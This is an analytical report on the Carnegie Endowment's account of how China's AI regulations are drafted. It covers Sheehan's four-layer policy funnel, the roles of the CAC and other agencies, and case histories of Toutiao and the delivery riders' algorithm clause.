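# The Carnegie Endowment's account of how Chinese AI regulations are made

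## Carnegie's papers and the Chinese institutions they describe

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly through binding national rules on particular uses, such as news-feed algorithms, face-swapping video software and chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the first major rule of this kind in August 2021, and several more have followed. According to Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party leadership set priorities and limits, while mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and company researchers supply many of the ideas and some of the wording. He disagrees with the common assumption among foreign observers that Xi, who heads both the party and the state, decides what such a rule contains.

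Sheehan reads Chinese. He lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a correspondent for the World Post, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* page. Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy questions, so this report uses "Carnegie's account" to mean the views of Sheehan and a few coauthors.

### The papers, and the one that is missing

The account began with a short commentary, *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan 2022), which compared three Chinese bodies that were each promoting a different way to govern AI. Carnegie files it under the series title "Reverse Engineering Chinese AI Governance," after Sheehan's method of tracing a finished regulation's terms and clauses back to their sources.

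Sheehan planned the series proper as three papers. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), published on July 10, 2023, gives an overview of the rules, the people and the ministries, and presents a four-layer model of policymaking that Sheehan calls the policy funnel. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), published on February 27, 2024, applies this model to two regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on "deep synthesis," the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. In the second paper, Sheehan promised a "third and final paper" on the debates behind China's 2023 regulation of generative AI, the technology used in chatbots and image generators.

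That last paper seems never to have come out. In May 2026, Sheehan's website listed the 2024 paper but no later paper in the series. In December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's page for the *China AI Initiative*, which Sheehan codirects, still featured only the 2024 paper from the series. Both pages list only selected work, but it would be odd for them to omit a concluding paper.

In 2023 Sheehan planned for the final paper to explain how the technology company Tencent popularized the term "deep synthesis," but he moved that story into the 2024 paper. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) gives the generative AI debate only a few paragraphs, within a history of Chinese AI policy since 2017. Carnegie has published a detailed tracing only for the two earlier regulations. This gap matters for judging the whole account because, according to Singer and Sheehan, the generative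 AI draft provoked "unprecedented pushback" from Chinese experts, which should make it the best test of how much outsiders can change.

Carnegie's other work since 2024 leans toward the dangers of advanced AI and relations with the United States. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) described growing concern about extreme risks among Chinese scientists and, more tentatively, in party documents. Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyzed the second edition of an AI safety framework from China's most influential AI standards body. Sheehan's website also lists pieces on AI+, Beijing's campaign to spread AI through the economy, and on draft rules for companion chatbots. In July 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposed that each country reduce risks separately, out of self-interest, while exchanging some information about testing.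 In November, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2026) reported that Chinese technical and policy circles were skeptical of American calls to slow AI development but were not rejecting them outright, contrary to what state media had suggested.

### Two habits Sheehan writes against

Sheehan opens the 2023 paper by complaining that many foreign analysts treat Chinese AI regulations as meaningless pieces of paper because Xi and the party can disregard their own rules whenever they like. He grants that this view has some basis in reality, but companies can't ignore the rules as the party can. An app developer in Beijing still has to file documents, label content and pass assessments. Sheehan expects the resulting design choices to spread abroad with Chinese products and to steer Chinese research toward the techniques needed for compliance.

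American politicians tend to use the rules to make points in domestic debates. Sheehan cites Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who in 2023 called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a geopolitical adversary "write the rules of the road" for AI. This presents Chinese regulation as a bid for global leadership. Sheehan thinks leadership is at most a "nice-to-have" for Beijing, and his evidence is fairly persuasive. A government that wanted to lead the world's debate on AI would be unlikely to start with recommendation algorithms, a marginal topic in that debate, or to write a regulation that never uses the term "artificial intelligence." Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, and when it ran late they described having to go first as an added difficulty.

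Sheehan's papers cover only part of Chinese AI policy. The 2023 paper covers national documents that explicitly and primarily aim to govern AI or algorithms. It leaves out the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, local rules on driverless cars and the many policies that subsidize the industry. The 2024 paper is narrower still, covering only regulations that the CAC drafted for public-facing algorithms and generative AI. An account based on one regulator's rules may not hold for other areas, such as industrial policy, where other ministries lead and far more money is involved.

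### The party and the state

China's Communist Party and government have parallel hierarchies, which analysts together call the party-state. The party ranks above the government. Its Central Committee has roughly two hundred full members and usually meets about once a year in full sessions called plenums. Between plenums, the Politburo's roughly two dozen senior leaders hold power, above all the handful on its Standing Committee, which Xi Jinping leads. The Politburo also holds "collective study sessions," where an expert lectures the members on a topic such as AI.

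These party bodies tell the ministries what to work on but don't draft AI regulations themselves. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued a five-year outline for building a law-based society, which included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of internet issues. It was the first party document to ask specifically for measures on either. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, which Sheehan describes as a once-in-five-years meeting that sets economic and social policy, made a similar request about AI safety.

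On the government side, the National People's Congress is the legislature. Its nearly three thousand deputies meet once a year, and a smaller standing committee passes most laws. The State Council is the rough equivalent of the U.S. Cabinet and sits above the ministries. Neither body took part in writing the first AI regulations, though both would have to handle a national AI law. The work fell to the level below them, where half a dozen agencies matter:

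- The CAC, which dates from 2014, exists to control online content and has since expanded into cybersecurity and data. It is "one organization with two nameplates," meaning that it belongs to the party bureaucracy and also has an identity within the government. It drafted all three of the main AI regulations.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial and commercial technology. It also supervises an influential think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests and certifies AI systems.
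- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) deals with research and development. It led the rollout of the 2017 national AI plan and sponsors the expert committee that writes AI ethics principles.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation is the main antitrust authority.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, came to AI regulation late, in 2023, and speaks for growth.

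These agencies compete. In the 2022 commentary, Sheehan compared the CAC's binding rules with the academy's testing tools and MOST's ethics guidelines. He judged that the CAC was in the strongest position because its approach was the most mature and it had the most bureaucratic weight. He also thought this might not last, because the CAC specializes in controlling what people read online, and a ministry like MIIT would have a better claim to lead on medical AI or autonomous vehicles.

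### From laws to ethical principles

Chinese AI policy documents vary widely in force. National laws, which the National People's Congress or its standing committee passes, have the most. China has no comprehensive AI law. In June 2023 the State Council announced it would begin preparing one, and Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, but none did. Two years after the announcement, Singer and Sheehan reported that China had delayed the law in favor of incremental changes to its existing rules.

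Ministries and agencies issue the next tier of regulations, which includes the CAC's rules on AI. These regulations bind companies but rank below national laws and the State Council's regulations. Their titles can mislead an English reader, because "provisions" and "measures" sound like different things but are in practice the same kind of instrument.

Technical standards supply details that the regulations leave vague. For example, a regulation may require a "conspicuous label" on synthetic media, and a standard then specifies what labeling involves. Many standards come from TC260, a committee associated with the CAC. Its draft security requirements for generative AI gave developers a clearer, though still burdensome, way to comply. Standards are often formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to follow them because they describe how to satisfy the regulator.

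Plans set goals and mobilize money and officials, but they do not regulate what a company's product may do. The best known is the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, which set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 and included a rough timetable for regulation. Ethical principles are even weaker than plans. MOST's expert committee issued eight governance principles in 2019 and six ethical norms in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control. Sheehan classes the 2021 norms as "soft law" that did not necessarily represent the party leadership's views.

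A document's legal rank does not reliably indicate its political weight, however. The Central Committee's 2020 outline was not a law and placed no duty on any company, but regulations on both AI topics it named followed within two years. A brief mention in a party document can therefore matter more than a detailed set of ethical norms, if an agency acts on it.

### The three main regulations

Most of Carnegie's evidence concerns three regulations. The provisions on recommendation algorithms cover software that selects or ranks content for users, and systems that set prices or assign work to delivery drivers. The deep synthesis provisions govern the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video, and require the results to be labeled. The interim measures on generative AI cover much the same technology as the deep synthesis provisions, but were written with chatbots in mind and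 add requirements for training data.

| Regulation | CAC draft | Final text | In force | Who signed with the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 27, 2021 | December 31, 2021 | March 1, 2022 | MIIT, Public Security, Market Regulation |
| Deep synthesis | January 28, 2022 | November 25, 2022 | January 10, 2023 | MIIT, Public Security |
| Generative AI | April 11, 2023 | July 2023 | August 15, 2023 | NDRC and five other bodies |

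Writers date these two rules differently. Sheehan uses the years they were signed, 2021 and 2022, whereas Singer and Sheehan use the dates they took effect, March 2022 and January 2023.

The timing also explains why there are three regulations. Officials completed the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC soon decided that a regulation designed around deepfakes was inadequate for chatbots. It drafted a new one, which changed considerably in the three months before it was finalized. Sheehan's overview paper was published in the same month as the final text, so it analyzes the draft. Carnegie later added a note that the final version was "significantly less restrictive."

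Regulators have continued to add rules. In March 2025 they adopted labeling measures for AI-generated content, and these took effect that September. By July 2026, Sheehan was also describing strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is a problem for readers of these documents in translation because it covers both "safety" and "security," whose meanings now differ in English. "AI safety" usually suggests preventing accidents, dangerous misuse or a loss of human control, while "security" suggests protection against hackers, foreign powers or, in the Chinese context, politically unwelcome content.

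The choice of translation can change what a policy appears to be about. The recommendation algorithm regulation requires some companies to complete an *anquan* self-assessment. Sheehan explains that the evaluations in the first two regulations aimed to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights, though an English reader who sees "safety assessment" might imagine tests for dangerous capabilities. Senior leaders have also said for years that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks the context points more to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology than to the technical safety of the systems.

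Always translating *anquan* as "security" would also be a mistake, because Chinese officials do sometimes seem to mean large-scale accidents or uncontrollable systems. Sheehan uses one English word where the context makes the meaning clear and "safety/security" where it does not. The ambiguity may sometimes be deliberate. For example, in September 2023 a government-backed industry alliance set up a committee on AI *anquan* governance, and Sheehan translates its name with both words because the committee appears to deal with both safety and security.

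## The four-layer model and the evidence behind it

### From an event to a regulation

The four layers of Sheehan's policy funnel are real-world roots, Xi and party ideology, the "world of ideas," and the party and state bureaucracies. The draft rules on generative AI, one of Sheehan's cases, illustrate how a problem passes through them.

The first layer consists of conditions in China and abroad. A new technology, business model or social problem gives officials a reason to act, and economic and political circumstances limit what they can do about it. For generative AI, the reason was ChatGPT's performance and the public interest that followed. China's standing in AI and its growth prospects then affected how much regulation officials would accept. This layer produces only a sense that something has changed and may need a response.

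In the second layer, party ideology and Xi's priorities determine whether the change counts as a problem, and what kind. Sheehan uses "ideology" loosely, to cover the party's general view of the world as well as its formal doctrine. The party sees a fluent chatbot partly as a source of text that no editor has approved, whereas a foreign regulator might see only an office tool. The April 2023 draft therefore required providers to "embody Core Socialist Values." By the end of this stage, the problem is defined and a range of remedies is ruled out. Some issues get far more ideological analysis than others. Party media attacked algorithm-driven news apps in a series of editorials, but Sheehan says deepfakes received little such analysis because the threat was already clear.

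In the world of ideas, scholars, AI scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over the problem and its remedies. They turn a vague demand to do something about chatbots into specific proposals and attack proposals they consider unworkable. Much of the argument over the generative AI draft concerned its requirement that training data and generated content be "true and accurate," which no developer of language models could guarantee. Foreign ideas also enter the debate here, because Chinese scholars and journalists follow American and European debates closely. Sheehan calls this layer the most complex and "often the most consequential," although its debates inform the bureaucracy without settling policy.

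In the last layer, ministries and party bodies choose among these ideas, bargain over clauses and write the regulation. They also raise issues with the party leadership, so an order from the top may have started as a request from one of them. The CAC had worked on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes for years before the Central Committee asked for rules on both in 2020, and Sheehan credits the agency with getting the two topics onto the committee's list.

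Sheehan warns against reading the funnel as movement in one direction. He describes the layers as porous and writes that proposals "pinball forward and backward" between them. Their order and importance vary with the issue, and the 2024 paper adds that the process is "often ad hoc." With generative AI, for example, the CAC published a draft first, and the liveliest public debate came in response. These qualifications make the model more realistic but also harder to test, because hardly any sequence of events could contradict it. Sheehan also thinks most of the activity in writing AI rules has taken place in the third and fourth layers, and that claim can be tested.

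Where the layers are divided affects that claim. Sheehan's updated diagram places the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology in the world of ideas, along with the science ministry's think tank and its expert committee on AI governance. These bodies belong to the state or depend on it, so influence credited to the world of ideas is sometimes the influence of one ministry's experts. The diagram also puts the Central Committee in the bureaucratic layer and Xi, who leads it, in a layer above. Counting the committee's instructions as bureaucratic activity therefore shows less direction from the leadership than counting them as Xi's.

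### How much Xi decides

Sheehan acknowledges that Xi has intervened personally in several matters, including the crackdown on private tutoring, the cancellation of Ant Group's stock market listing and the "zero-COVID" lockdowns. On AI, he thinks Xi sets the "direction of travel" and acts as the "ultimate backstop." Officials work on what Xi prioritizes, choose approaches that suit his outlook and will not adopt a rule that directly contradicts his stated wishes. In 2018, for example, Xi called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, but left others to work out what that required.

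The claim grew firmer between the two papers. In 2023 Sheehan wrote that it "does not appear" that Xi had micromanaged AI governance "so far." The summary of the 2024 paper states that Xi and other top leaders "have not been the key players" in shaping the rules. The reasons Sheehan gave in 2023 better support the cautious version. State media had not described Xi as directing the regulations, though they often do so in other areas. The texts lacked the uncompromising approach to difficult trade-offs that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions. Many provisions also resembled earlier work by Chinese scholars and think tanks.

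Official explanations of the early rules fit what Sheehan observes about state media. In late 2019, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, answered questions about new rules on online audio and video, which covered deepfakes (*国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问*, 2019). The official explained the background by citing the growth of online video to 759 million users and the political and security risks of the new technology, without mentioning Xi.

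But Xi had already spoken about this subject in January 2019, when he took the Politburo to the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, for a study session on the media. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated media development* (2019), he called for experiments with AI in gathering and distributing news, and for stronger management of new media under the law. China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem* quotes him as saying that year, "We must use mainstream values to steer algorithms." The China Media Project, a research group, points out that "mainstream" in Chinese political language refers to the party's priorities rather than to prevailing opinion.

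The same words then appeared in regulations. In September 2019 the CAC published draft rules requiring platforms to steer users toward material that reflected "mainstream values," as reported in The Star's *China's Internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'* (2019). The final regulation on recommendation algorithms, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to favor conforming content on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. The Chinese text of the regulation uses the same six characters, 主流价值导向, as Xi's sentence, which Wan Xinrong quotes in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, an academic article about the slogan.

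One of the regulation's central requirements can therefore be traced to Xi by Sheehan's own method. Sheehan quotes the requirement but traces a different term, "algorithmic recommendation," to a state media campaign in 2017. The matching wording does not prove that Xi dictated the clause. Other officials may have used the phrase earlier, and the CAC had good reason to borrow the leader's words without being told to. The phrase also would not have helped anyone design a registry or an off switch. Still, Xi had named both the technology and the values it should serve at least two years before the regulation was finished, which is more specific than a general call for reliable and controllable AI.

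State media have associated Xi with AI rulemaking more openly since Sheehan wrote. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the Xinhua report translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for faster work on AI laws and regulations and for systems of risk monitoring and emergency response. He was still giving directions and leaving the drafting to others. An expert lectured before Xi spoke, and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* reports that the computer scientist Gao Wen did the same in 2018. Some of what Xi tells officials may therefore come from the world of ideas. In any case, Xi's silence about a particular regulation is weak evidence that he wasn't involved, because party leaders can give instructions that never become public.

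A different weakness of the argument from style is that it can detect only harsh interventions. Zero-COVID and the Ant Group affair are well known because they were so severe. If Xi had asked for something moderate, the result would look like any other CAC rule. The compromises in the regulation on recommendation algorithms also don't extend to control of the news. The regulation lets users switch off personalized recommendations and only encourages companies to make their rankings easier to understand, but it forbids companies to distribute news from organizations outside a range set by the state.

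In 2023, Sheehan mostly just promised to trace clauses to scholars, and he did part of that work in the 2024 paper. He connects protections for delivery workers to sociologists and a magazine exposé, the term "deep synthesis" to a Tencent report, and, more tentatively, the algorithm registry to a law professor's proposal. These are additions to regulations whose core, he stresses, came from the party's worries about online content. The worker protections also fit Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality, as did the antitrust drive that probably produced another clause. These cases show that outsiders can add to a regulation when their concerns agree with the leader's, but not what happens when the two conflict.

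Other writers give more weight to the second layer. China Observers calls the rules patchwork and ad hoc, as Sheehan might, but also finds a comprehensive ideological framework behind them. *Algorithmic Governance Through Integrated Communication*, a Chinese journal article, describes a system in which the party leads and coordinates, while regulators, standards and platforms each have an assigned role.

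Sheehan has since limited the claim. In an interview with the journalist Alex Colville, published as Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, he described AI regulation from 2021 to mid-2023 as a matter of managing public opinion, which leaders could leave to the CAC. Since the generative AI rules of 2023, he said, the Politburo and the Central Committee have wanted more direct involvement because they now see AI as a question of national power. When asked how well these leaders understand the technology, he replied, "we don't really know." The original claim about Xi is therefore best read as a description of the first regulations, and it may not hold for later ones.

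### Why AI has been open to debate

Chinese scholars have almost no freedom to propose alternatives in public on a subject like Taiwan's status, and the list of sensitive subjects has grown under Xi. By comparison, Sheehan found the debate over AI regulation "unusually lively and open", and he tentatively suggests several reasons.

Scholars can influence China's AI rules partly because the questions are fairly technical. A dispute over what a company should disclose about its training data does not obviously challenge the party's right to rule. The problems are also new, and no government has a settled answer that Chinese officials could copy. Sheehan adds that in older areas of policy, ministries and state-owned companies have spent decades winning and defending privileges, so a scholar with a new proposal faces organized opposition. In 2023 few bodies had that kind of stake in how China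 regulated AI.

This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the openness may not last. As agencies build systems for registering and testing models, they gain a stake in defending them. Rising interest from the Politburo could narrow the range of opinions that are safe to express, though it could also give a well-connected adviser a larger audience. The explanation also doesn't extend to all AI policy. Subsidies for computer chips are technical too, but they involve large sums of money and established industries, which Sheehan thinks make debate harder.

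### Four motives and their order

The 2023 paper attributes three main goals and one minor goal to the regulations. The most important is to make AI serve the party's agenda, above all by controlling information to maintain political and social stability. As evidence of this priority, Sheehan notes that regulators first targeted software that spreads or fabricates online content.

The next goal is to deal with AI's social, ethical and economic effects on Chinese people. Sheehan thinks foreigners overlook this goal even though it is obvious. He attributes it chiefly to the scholars, journalists and technocrats who contribute to the rules, whom he describes as "much like their counterparts abroad." They cannot address certain topics, but they sincerely care about questions like how an algorithm sets a courier's pay.

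The third goal is to help China become the world leader in AI. The last is to lead in AI regulation, which Sheehan considers a small bonus.

This ranking combines the motives of different people. Information control is the party leadership's priority, while concern for couriers comes largely from outside the leadership, so the order partly reflects who prevails when they disagree. It may also depend on the date, since Sheehan drew up the list before the milder final rules on generative AI came out. He later told Colville that other parts of the bureaucracy had objected to sacrificing the AI industry for censorship. Information control still came first, as the CAC continued to test chatbots intensively for unacceptable content. But concern for industrial growth had limited that control in a way that the first two regulations gave little reason to expect, and the third goal probably counted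 for more than the second in this case.

### Tracing a regulation backward

Reverse engineering begins with a finished regulation. Sheehan breaks the text into terms, concepts and requirements, and looks for a term unusual enough to trace. He then searches state-run newspapers for its first appearances and treats how often it recurs as a rough proxy for the party's interest. From 2014 to 2016, "algorithmic recommendation" and a close variant appeared about once every couple of months, usually as a passing mention in a business or technology story. From late 2016 the articles became more frequent, and many of them discussed the risks. Sheehan also considers whether an article prepares readers for future action or justifies what the party has already done.

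Sheehan next follows the idea through think tank reports, industry committees, earlier regulations and successive drafts. Because "deep synthesis" entered the Chinese AI vocabulary only in 2020, he looks for "deepfake" in earlier sources. He also looks for new signatures on a regulation. The antitrust authority signed only the final version of the rules on recommendation algorithms, which had a new clause against monopolistic conduct, so he infers that the authority asked for the clause. Finally, where he can, he asks people who advised the drafters.

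Readers can check much of the evidence because the newspapers, reports and drafts are public. This is a considerable advantage over accounts of Chinese politics that rely only on anonymous insiders. The method also reveals connections that the final text doesn't show, such as a company's influence on the name of a regulation.

Tracing terms, however, is biased toward ideas with distinctive names. Experts and companies tend to coin technical terms, which are easy to date, while Party leaders tend to use stock phrases that appear in too many documents for a search to reveal much. "Positive energy," for example, is in both the regulation on recommendation algorithms and the 2021 policy document that DigiChina translated as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms*. A researcher who traces only the unusual terms will find more influence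 from the world of ideas than one who gives the stock phrases equal attention.

Starting from adopted rules also leaves out ideas that failed. The August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms would have barred companies from using discriminatory or biased tags to classify users, but the final version dropped that language, as DigiChina notes in its list of changes. Comparing drafts can reveal deletions like this one, but not proposals that officials rejected before publishing anything, or exposés that angered readers and led to no rule. Without those cases, nobody can estimate how often outsiders succeed, because ten successful ideas could be out of twelve that scholars pressed for or out of a thousand.

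A proposal that came before a regulation did not necessarily cause it. A law professor called for an algorithm registry in 2016, and the CAC created one several years later. But China had a long tradition of registering things, from books to websites, and an expert whom the CAC consulted had pointed to New York City's directory of government algorithms. The idea could have come from any of these sources, or from several together. Sheehan acknowledges this uncertainty, and he also says it is a mystery how "deep synthesis" entered the drafting process.

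Interviews could settle such questions, but the 2024 paper neither names the advisers it relies on nor gives their number. Their anonymity is understandable, given the risks of discussing internal deliberations with a foreign researcher, but it prevents readers from judging how close they were to the decisions. Advisers may also overrate the effect of public debate, since many of them take part in it. Of the three outside contributions that Sheehan traces at length, advisers involved in the drafting directly confirmed only the worker protections.

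Studying only CAC rules probably also tilts the evidence toward the model. Sheehan himself observes that the CAC is especially responsive to public outcry because it monitors online discussion. The agency also lacks technical and legal expertise on AI, so it depends on outside advice. A study of the CAC is therefore likely to find that journalists and scholars have more influence than a study of, say, military procurement would.

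### What would show the model wrong

Sheehan wants the model to help predict new rules, and its record so far is mixed. He expected a national AI law, partly because China had issued years of narrow internet rules before the broad Cybersecurity Law of 2017. The AI law has yet to come, and in September 2024 he told Colville that the text would most likely take another two years or more. He also thought the CAC might not keep its lead, but it has kept at least a large role. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy document on AI agents, and a CAC official explained it to reporters, as translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

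Neither outcome is strong evidence against the funnel, which does not specify how long any stage should take or which agency should win. Internal documents would be stronger evidence. If an internal instruction showed Xi or the Politburo Standing Committee choosing particular clauses before the experts had met, the claim about Xi would fail for that regulation. A complete early draft would also weaken the case for the funnel if it already contained the provisions that Sheehan credits to later public debate. Such documents rarely become public, so their absence so far proves little.

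A more practical test would compare successful ideas with failures. Before looking at what regulators adopted, a researcher could collect proposals that Chinese scholars, journalists and companies made about AI between 2017 and 2022, and record how much publicity each received and how well it fit party priorities. If proposals with strong public support did no better than obscure ones that fit those priorities equally well, public advocacy would have added little, and officials would merely have been picking from a large supply of ideas those that suited their existing plans.

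## How journalists, scholars and Tencent shaped the first two regulations

The best evidence for Sheehan's claim about outside influence comes from three histories, about a news app, food-delivery riders and the official name for deepfakes. In each, public documents establish some of the connections and participants told Sheehan about others. The rest are inferences from timing or similar wording, and a history that starts and ends with well-documented events can still depend on one of these inferences.

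### Toutiao and the missing editor

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. Its software tracked what each reader clicked on and chose further stories to match. The company claimed 175 million monthly users in 2016, who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on the app, according to TechNode's *Chinese state media criticizes AI-driven news distribution, naming Toutiao* (2017). In *Arguing with Robots*, Laskai mentions a Chinese friend who liked Toutiao mainly because it filtered out the "brainwashing media," meaning state media.

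In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave an interview to the business magazine Caijing. He described Toutiao as a neutral platform that matched people with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. News media had to hold values and educate people, he said, but his company didn't, "because we are not a media." He also said it didn't need an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year, Xi had told official news outlets that their surname must be "the party." Sheehan thinks Zhang probably believed that such demands did not apply to Toutiao, a private company.

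Soon afterward, on December 23, the *People's Daily* ran an editorial arguing that an era of algorithms had an even greater need for "editors-in-chief" who could guard, guide and lead. The editorial didn't mention Toutiao, but its date and its use of "editors-in-chief" make it safe to infer that Zhang was the target.

The newspaper returned to the subject in July 2017 with a commentary accusing news apps of flooding readers' screens with low-quality stories. The China Media Project translated its title as "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms." In September the newspaper's website ran articles on three consecutive days that singled out Toutiao. They blamed vulgar content on the loss of human editors, warned that readers were living in an "information cocoon," and accused the company of infringing copyright. The series ended with a call for the government to improve its regulations.

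The *People's Daily* was criticizing a competitor. Chinese newspapers were losing readers to apps like Toutiao, and two well-known city papers had recently closed. Much of the July commentary advised traditional media on how to adapt without giving up their standards, and the complaint about copyright was partly a commercial grievance. Some of the hostility that Sheehan attributes to party ideology may therefore have come from business rivalry.

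Still, the attacks had an obvious political motive. They came in the same year as the State Council's plan for world leadership in AI, when officials were giving contracts and data to companies that made facial and speech recognition systems. Laskai attributes the difference in treatment to how each technology served the party. Recognition systems helped it monitor people, while Toutiao gave readers what they wanted. The company seems to have understood this. At a forum it held that September, executives showed propaganda and internet officials a new database for identifying and suppressing rumors.

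This didn't protect it for long. In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the CAC, the internet regulator, summoned Toutiao's managers and criticized them for spreading vulgar content and operating a news platform without a permit. Two days later the company replaced its feed of social news with a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's slogans, that carried stories in line with the party's message. In March 2018 state television accused the company of running illegal medical advertisements. In April the CAC ordered app stores to remove Toutiao for three weeks. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that three other apps were suspended too. The broadcasting regulator then permanently banned Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance app for sharing jokes.

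Zhang posted an apology at about four in the morning on April 11. In the China Media Project's translation, he wrote that "technology must be led by the socialist core value system." He promised to strengthen an "editor-in-chief responsibility system," to distribute more content from authoritative (in practice, party-controlled) media, and to expand the content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. He had given in on the exact point he had disputed with the *People's Daily* sixteen months earlier. Because he was under so much pressure, the apology is better evidence of what officials wanted to hear than of what he believed.

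The CAC then turned the same demands into general rules. A broad regulation on online content in December 2019 required platforms to use personalization to promote "positive" material and to adjust their trending lists by hand. The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms repeated these duties in more detail. Its final text also required a permit for online news services, which was probably an existing duty, since officials had faulted Toutiao for lacking one in 2017. The user's right to switch off recommendations may also draw on the July 2017 commentary, which criticized apps for not giving readers "the right of refusal," but nobody has shown that the drafters had this in mind.

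Documents therefore establish nearly every step in the Toutiao case, from the interview to the regulation, but the motive is Sheehan's inference. He argues that since 1949 the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and that Toutiao gave this decision to software. He acknowledges that the apps had other faults; an employee of a similar app told him that the team put more sexual content into people's feeds whenever the number of monthly users began to fall. But officials could have dealt with pornography and false advertising without telling companies which stories to put on their front pages. The rules on trending lists make sense only if the party cared who selected the news. The party was still concerned about this in August 2021, the month of the draft regulation, when the main propaganda agencies issued their own guidelines on limiting algorithms'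 role in distributing content, as Qu reports in *China's top propaganda agencies want to limit the role of algorithms*.

The main idea here came from inside the party-state. Zhang provoked the campaign, but the party's newspaper defined the problem and its regulators imposed the remedy. The case supports Sheehan's view that these rules began with the party's worries about content, but it offers little evidence of how far outsiders can change them.

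### The riders' clause

The regulation that grew out of the dispute over news apps also contains a clause on pay and rest for people whose work an algorithm assigns, although these matters had no obvious connection to the CAC's usual work. Carnegie first explained the clause's origins in a commentary by Sheehan and Du (2022), *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. Its title credits the workers, whereas Sheehan's 2024 paper mainly credits sociologists and journalists. The later account fits the evidence better, as the arrests of labor organizers show.

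By 2020 China had about six million food-delivery riders, most of them on electric scooters. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market, and their software assigned each order, chose the route, set the deadline and calculated the fee. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had studied these systems since 2017 and had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders. She called the riders' speeding and running of red lights an "inverse algorithm," a way of working that the deadlines forced on them. In Wuhan, a team led by sociologist Zheng Guanghuai found that monthly earnings of 10,000 yuan, which had drawn many people to the job, had become very rare as the platforms ended subsidies and more riders joined.

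On September 8, 2020, the magazine *Renwu* ("People") published a long investigation that drew on both researchers. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020) is a translation with commentary. A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders said the navigation system directed them against traffic and, in one case, through a wall. Part-time riders lost half their fee for a delivery if they were even a minute late. In the first half of 2017, Shanghai traffic police recorded a rider killed or injured about every two days.

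The magazine blamed managers as well as software. Meituan's system stopped sending orders to a rider who already had twelve, but in bad weather the station manager could assign more by hand, up to 26 at once. A supervisor at Ele.me said that managers did this to push riders to their limits, not to help them. A rule about algorithms could therefore address only part of what *Renwu* had described.

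Readers viewed the article more than three million times through its original link on the social media site Weibo alone. The companies reacted almost immediately. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility. Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) attributed these concessions to the media exposure. Many commentators objected that Ele.me was passing its responsibility to its customers. A prominent anchor on state television demanded that the platforms treat riders as "people, not machines."

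The path from scholarship to magazine to public anger is well documented. Lai Youxuan's article in *Renwu* quotes the sociologists, and *控制之外* ("Beyond Control"; Sun, Liang and Liu, 2025) credits it with starting a wide debate on algorithms and the control of labor, Sun's own field. The sociologists and Lai were outsiders only in a limited sense. Sun works for a state academy, and *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publisher, though it has a reputation for risky stories. The article was still partly censored, according to RealTime Mandarin, a newsletter on Chinese media.

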